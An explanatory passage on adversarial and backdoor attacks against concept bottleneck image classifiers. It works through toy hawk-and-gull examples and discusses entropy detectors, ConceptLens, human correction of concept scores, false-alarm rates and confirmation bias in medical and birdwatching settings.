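The entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. In every layer of the vision model tested, wrong predictions and adversarial images had higher entropy than correct predictions on ordinary images. The adversarial images came from the fast gradient sign method, which changes the pixels in one step and is much weaker than projected gradient descent.

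In the toy hawk example, the original scores (0.9, 0.8, 0.2) have a total entropy of about 1.9 bits. The attack that changed the hawk's class but kept its readings moved the scores to about (0.5, 0.5, 0.41) and raised the total to almost 3 bits, so such a detector might catch it. An erasure attack can lower the total instead. The scores (0.9, 0.05, 0.2) still give "hawk", since s is 0.1, but the bill reads as clearly absent. Their entropy is only about 1.5 bits, so the altered image looks more trustworthy than the original.

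*What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) presents ConceptLens, a detector that screens images before they reach the classifier, and tests it on small colour photographs with six attacks, including projected gradient descent and Carlini–Wagner. For detection, ConceptLens uses the sentence "this is an image of" followed by the attacked label. Because it tests the class rather than a list of concepts, it would miss a false bone spur reported alongside a correct grade. A defender could instead try a sentence for each concept, which would be closer to how a person checks the concepts against the image.

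### Correcting the concepts by hand

If someone notices a false concept, intervention can repair the damage and, in principle, completely undo an attack through the image. When a person replaces every concept score with its true value, the class predictor f receives nothing that depends on the altered pixels, so the perturbation can't affect the class. This holds only if the model has no side channel and nobody has poisoned f.

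Checking every concept for one bird photograph requires 112 judgements, which would take more than nine minutes at five seconds each. A birdwatcher who can make all of them may be able to identify the bird without the model. In practice, people would correct only the concepts that look wrong, which can make the model's answer worse.

Suppose g gives a hawk without a red wing the scores (0.1, 0.95, 0). The sum s is 0.5, so the class is "hawk". An attacker adds a false red wing and weakens the other evidence, which changes the scores to (0.8, 0.55, 0.3). Now s is 0.8 and the class is still "hawk". The birdwatcher sees the false red wing and sets its score to 0, but leaves the other readings alone because they are correct. This lowers s to -0.8 and changes the class to "gull". Confirming the hooked bill by setting its score to 1 raises s to 0.1 and restores "hawk".

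A safer procedure would have the user confirm correct readings as well as change wrong ones. Confirming readings can also defeat an attack that leaves them all correct. For the scores (0.51, 0.51, 0.445), which the toy model classifies as a gull, confirming only the hooked bill raises s to almost 1 and brings back "hawk". But without a warning, the user would have no reason to confirm anything.

A user can set off a backdoor by accurately correcting a concept. Suppose the CAT attack has trained the model to output "hawk" when a bird has a striped breast and a white throat, and a particular gull has both. If the concept predictor g misses the white throat, the trigger is incomplete and the model may classify the gull correctly. A birdwatcher who adds the missing concept completes the trigger. This is unlikely with a trigger of 20 concepts, but plausible with two.

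Detectors could flag images for people to check, but people would spend much of their time on false alarms. Suppose an attacker alters 10 of every 10,000 images, and a detector has AmI's reported detection rate of 94% and false positive rate of 9.91%. It would correctly flag about nine altered images and wrongly flag about 990 unaltered ones, so a person would check roughly a hundred unaltered images for each altered one.

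The person also has to resist the model's suggestion. Baniecki and Biecek warn of visual confirmation bias, the tendency to see a match because one expects it, and cite a large study by Kim and colleagues on explanations. That study compared prototype networks with heat maps, so it doesn't measure how people respond to named concepts. A false concept name could be easier to reject than a vague heat map, or it could lead a doctor to see a bone spur that isn't there.

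Even without an attack, a concept's score may not measure the concept it is named after. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that inspection and intervention depend on the model having learned the intended concepts rather than shortcuts. It asks whether a concept's score is stable when the developer changes the label predictor. If the score for "bone spur" depends on which f the developer trained alongside g, it partly reflects how the model was trained, not just the condition of the knee. A doctor who sees that such a score disagrees with the X-ray can't tell whether the cause is an attack or an ordinary flaw in the model.

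The best-known results on intervention don't test a doctor's judgement. The X-ray simulation by Koh and colleagues used unaltered images and values that radiologists had already recorded, so it can't show whether a doctor would correct a bone spur that the model wrongly reports.
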